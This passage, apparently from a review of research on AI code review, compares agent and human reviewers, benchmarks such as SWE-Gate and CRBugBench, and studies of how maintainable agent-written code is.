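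False alarms are a major drawback of AI reviewers. *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a rival tool, compares agents against a fixed list of known issues. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, was in a group that found 23 to 29 percent of the listed issues, with only 7 to 8 percent of comments matching one. OpenAI's Codex found 5 percent of the issues, and 28 percent of its comments matched one. These precision figures are probably too low, because a correct comment about an issue missing from the list counts as a false alarm. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that existing tools consistently have low detection rates when the evidence for a defect emerges over several rounds of discussion and revision.

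### Whether agents should replace human reviewers

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Monperrus argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for most changes. His best argument is against having AI write the code and a person approve it, as many companies do. The volume of code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same, so people approve changes because the code looks right and the tests pass. Their approval then delays the release without giving any real assurance. Monperrus would have an independent agent review the code instead, and call in a person when the agent is unsure or the change is risky.

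The company that doubled its pull requests fits this account, since reviewers there approved about half of them without comment. So does the hypothetical example of 100 bugs, where if overload cuts the number human reviewers catch from 30 to 10, they find only two that the agent misses.

His evidence that agents review well is weaker. It is mostly SWE-bench scores, which measure whether an agent can fix a bug that someone has already described, and studies of older systems. CRBugBench supports his claim better than the work he cites, but the best agent in it still missed a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught. Evidence that hurried people find few bugs doesn't show that an agent finds enough of them.

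Monperrus admits that a model may overlook the same faults as the model that wrote the code, especially if both are from the same family. He suggests requiring several different agents to agree. This helps more when the agents are more independent. Two independent reviewers who each found 72 percent of the bugs would together find 92 percent. In CRBugBench, using multiple agents improved performance by only 4.7 percent, at more than five times the cost. The agents probably missed many of the same bugs, although the limit of five comments may also have lowered the score.

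He still wants people to approve high-risk changes, new architecture, and code for which a named person is legally accountable. That leaves much of the disagreement about design with human reviewers. Someone also has to decide which changes are routine, and a small change can commit a project to a design for years.

In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied the opposite case, agent instruction files. These are plain-language documents, such as `AGENTS.md`, that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. No compiler or test can show that a rule in such a file is true, current or needed, so review is the only check. They collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised in 446 pull requests, and ran three AI reviewers on the same changes with the whole repository available.

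OpenCode, running a DeepSeek model, raised 3.9 percent of the human reviewers' concerns, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2 percent, and Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3 percent. Together they covered 6.9 percent. The tools almost never questioned whether a rule should exist, whereas one human reviewer, a maintainer of the Java framework Quarkus, asked whether the project really wanted AI systems using a certain feature. Authors acted on 71 percent of the concerns that all three tools missed and whose outcome is known, so the human reviewers were not just nitpicking.

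Yang, He and Zhou conclude that the agents fail because these files have no objective standard of correctness, but their figures only partly support this. The best result was 9 of 134 concerns (7 percent) for commands and links that don't work, which an agent can check, and 5 of 98 (5 percent) for unwarranted rules, which are purely a matter of judgment. The best agent did about twice as well on correctness overall as on whether content belonged in the file, but both rates were below 5 percent. Something else must explain most of the failure. A third of the concerns were about something missing from the file, and a reader can think of many things to add to any document. In a third of cases, Codex also dismissed the change in a one-sentence review.

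Nobody measured how often a second maintainer would match the first, though the rate would probably be above 4 percent. In the Lucent inspections, two people reading the same code typically found none of the same defects, so a low match with one person's list isn't enough to show that a reviewer is poor. The agents also got no credit for valid concerns that the human reviewers hadn't raised.

One of the published errors also looks doubtful. Codex and Claude Code both said that Java 25 was the latest long-term-support version, which the researchers describe as an invention because the human reviewer had confirmed Java 21. But Java 25 is a long-term-support version, released in September 2025. The agents may have given an answer that was correct when they ran but not when the code change was made.

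The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Yang, He and Zhou say that the same agents review source code competently, and Monperrus's proposal is mainly about source code. On the evidence so far, agent review is a good way to find functional defects that a person would overlook, and a person can then confirm each report. An agent's view on whether a rule or a class should exist is better treated as another reviewer's opinion.

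Practitioners, like researchers, are divided. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, used language models to analyse 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads. Some writers see human review as the new bottleneck, and others think teams can drop it entirely. Still others warn that developers will stop understanding their own code if they stop reviewing it. Monperrus proposes that agents write explanations instead, though he concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation. Detection benchmarks can't settle the disagreement because they don't measure understanding, which is a benefit of review even when the reviewer finds no defects.

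Agarwal and colleagues propose that AI's effect on review depends on the team's expertise and how it organises the work. They built this theory from what people write, which may not match what they do, and some of the texts may be advertising or the output of a language model. Such claims are also hard to check. In their own GitHub data, the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent in early 2026, the usual rate for human-written ones. But at the company that doubled its output, human review became rarer over a similar period. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones also depends on whether the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer.

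### Turning review comments into tests

Reviewers can disagree because they have different requirements in mind, and a test can remove that source of disagreement. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from maintainers' review comments. One comment came from a pull request to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. The pull request's author had changed a public data format to leave certain extra fields out of the program's output. A reviewer pointed out that this would break other people's code and suggested adding an optional parameter. One test can check that the fields disappear, and another that code written for the old format still works.

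The researchers built each task in stages:

1. They collected comments from merged pull requests in well-established Python projects. A language model extracted the requests that reviewers had stated explicitly, and split comments that contained several.
2. They dropped any request that merely restated the original issue, or that every working fix would satisfy anyway.
3. An AI agent found a suitable place in another project, inserted a bug there, and wrote one test for the bug and a separate test for the reviewer's requirement.
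4. The agent also wrote two repairs, one that ignored the requirement and one that met it, and the researchers ran the tests on every version.

| Version of the code | Functional test | Requirement test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original project | Pass | – |
| With the inserted bug | Fail | – |
| Repair that ignores the requirement | Pass | Fail |
| Repair that meets the requirement | Pass | Pass |

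The third row matters most because it shows that a program can work and still violate what the reviewer asked for. After further checks by a model and by people, 303 tasks in 75 projects remained. One requires that when a program rejects an unsupported data type, the error message names the type.

The researchers then gave four models the bug report and the requirement, and repeated the experiment without the requirement.

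| Model | Repairs that pass the functional test (of 303) | Of those, also meet the requirement | Share meeting it | Share when not told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 160 | 70% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 130 | 64% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 120 | 64% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 13 | 46% | 21% |

Of the 644 working repairs, 221 failed a requirement that the model had been given. Stating the requirements still helped. GPT-5.5 violated about 104 requirements when they were not stated and 67 when they were, so roughly a third of its violations were due to missing information. Adding a requirement may also make the original bug harder to fix, since GPT-5.4-mini fixed it 10 percentage points less often when given one. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

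Most of these requirements concern how a program reports errors or formats its data, so they affect behaviour, and a violation is a functional defect once someone has stated the requirement. The CardDemo specialists, who disagreed about how much of the old interface to keep, could have used tests like these, but only after someone had decided what to keep. A test can show that a change breaks the old format, but the maintainers still have to decide whether to allow that, perhaps in a major new release.

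He, Wang and colleagues had to leave out requests about naming and formatting, vague requests, and requirements that prescribe one particular implementation. They say some review requirements can't yet be expressed as tests. For example, the shipping-label method from earlier produces the same label whether it sits in `Invoice` or in `Customer`, so no test of the output can tell the two designs apart.

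A test can inspect the source code instead, but it may only enforce one reviewer's taste. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, also turned human comments into tests. They gave each AI reviewer's comments to a coding agent, which revised the code, and then ran the tests on the result. Four review tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved only about 40 percent of the tasks. In one task, a field held up to 200 characters of text, and the human reviewer asked for a `TextField`, which has no such limit. Claude Code noticed the limit but suggested raising or documenting it. Its review failed because the test checked for `TextField` in the source.

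Zhang and colleagues count this as a strength of their method, because removing the limit solves the root problem. But a longer limit might have served the product just as well. The reviewer's reason was that someone might enter three column names of 60 characters each, and those would have fitted within a longer limit. The 40 percent therefore partly measures how often the tools proposed the same solution as one particular reviewer.

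### What a design costs later

A design judgment, like the one about the sales-tax function earlier, is largely a forecast, and a second reviewer can only add another forecast. If both reviewers expect the company to expand to 20 countries and it stays in two, they agree but are both wrong. Both were trying to predict how much time developers would spend on later changes, so measuring that time can reveal an error they share.

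Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, measured later cost without waiting for it. They used existing benchmarks in which an agent has to resolve a real issue in a real project:

1. They deleted the bodies of the functions involved, leaving only their names and parameters.
2. An AI agent rewrote the functions. The researchers kept its version only if it passed the project's existing tests and hadn't already resolved the issue.
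3. The same agent then tried to resolve the issue twice, once starting from its own version and once from the original human code.

The second task and its tests are the same both times, so any difference should come from who wrote the starting code. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of resolved issues when agents built on agent-written code.

| Benchmark | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
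| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on agent-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but most of the evidence comes from SWE-Bench Pro, where three of the four models did clearly worse on about 260 tasks. Judging by the percentages, the SWE-Bench Multilingual comparison used only 32 tasks, so each difference there amounts to a single task, and the FeatBench comparison used 16.

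Across the full data, the two starting points led to different outcomes in 454 cases. The agent succeeded only on the human code in about 292 of them and only on the agent-written code in 162. Some of these differences would have appeared even with identical starting code, because an agent doesn't produce the same patch every time. If chance explained all 162 and as many in the other direction, the real effect would be about 130 cases.

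Patel and colleagues then looked for features of the code that predicted which version would fail. Traditional measures of complexity in the rewritten functions, such as the number of possible paths through a function, predicted almost nothing. But when the agent had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, the odds that only the human version would succeed were 1.83 times as high. For example, an agent might return an empty value where the human code would have stopped with an error, a difference the existing tests didn't catch.

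These changes alter behaviour, so by the definitions used here they are functional differences, not design problems. An AI judge traced the failed test back to one of them in about a fifth of the cases examined. Another explanation is that the models had seen the original projects in training, including the eventual human fix. That familiarity would make the human code easier for them to build on, whatever the quality of its design. The experiment is therefore good evidence that tests miss things that matter later, but weaker evidence about design.

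In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) ran automatic analysis tools on 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, and on versions that AI models wrote from written descriptions of the same functions. They did not ask anyone to change the code. The AI versions had about half the lines and half the branching. By traditional measures they should be easier to maintain, but Patel and colleagues' agents usually had more trouble with agent-written code.

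The AI version may be simpler partly because it does less, since a short description rarely mentions every special case the original function handles. Improta and colleagues also found that complexity measures carried little information about defects after controlling for size. Warnings from analysis tools are only predictions of problems. The AI versions had more security warnings, and more severe ones, than human code in Python and Java, but fewer severe memory-safety warnings in C.

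Agents may also struggle with different things from people. Clear names matter a great deal to a tired developer, but perhaps less to a model that can reread the whole file in seconds. Patel and colleagues did not study people modifying agent-written code because that would have required recruiting many developers. To test this, one group would write a feature with or without AI help, and other developers would extend it without knowing which version they had, while researchers recorded their time and mistakes.

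The number of developers is a real obstacle, because people differ so much. Suppose completion times have a standard deviation of half their average, and a better design saves 10 percent of the time. The number needed for each version is about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times 7.84\times 0.5^2}{0.1^2}\approx 390$$

where σ is the standard deviation and δ the saving, both as shares of the average time. That is nearly 800 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting one difference between two designs. Having each developer work on both kinds of code would reduce the number, but they would learn from the first task.

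Real projects provide more data but less control. The most skilled developers may get the worst code to maintain, some code never needs another change, and the cost may only become visible after the people who chose the design have left. Luck also affects the outcome. A team that built for 20 countries and stayed in two wasted its effort, but its forecast may have been sensible at the time. Maintenance costs across many projects can be evidence that a kind of design tends to be worthwhile, but they can seldom establish which of two reviewers was right about a single pull request, and they are only known after the merge.
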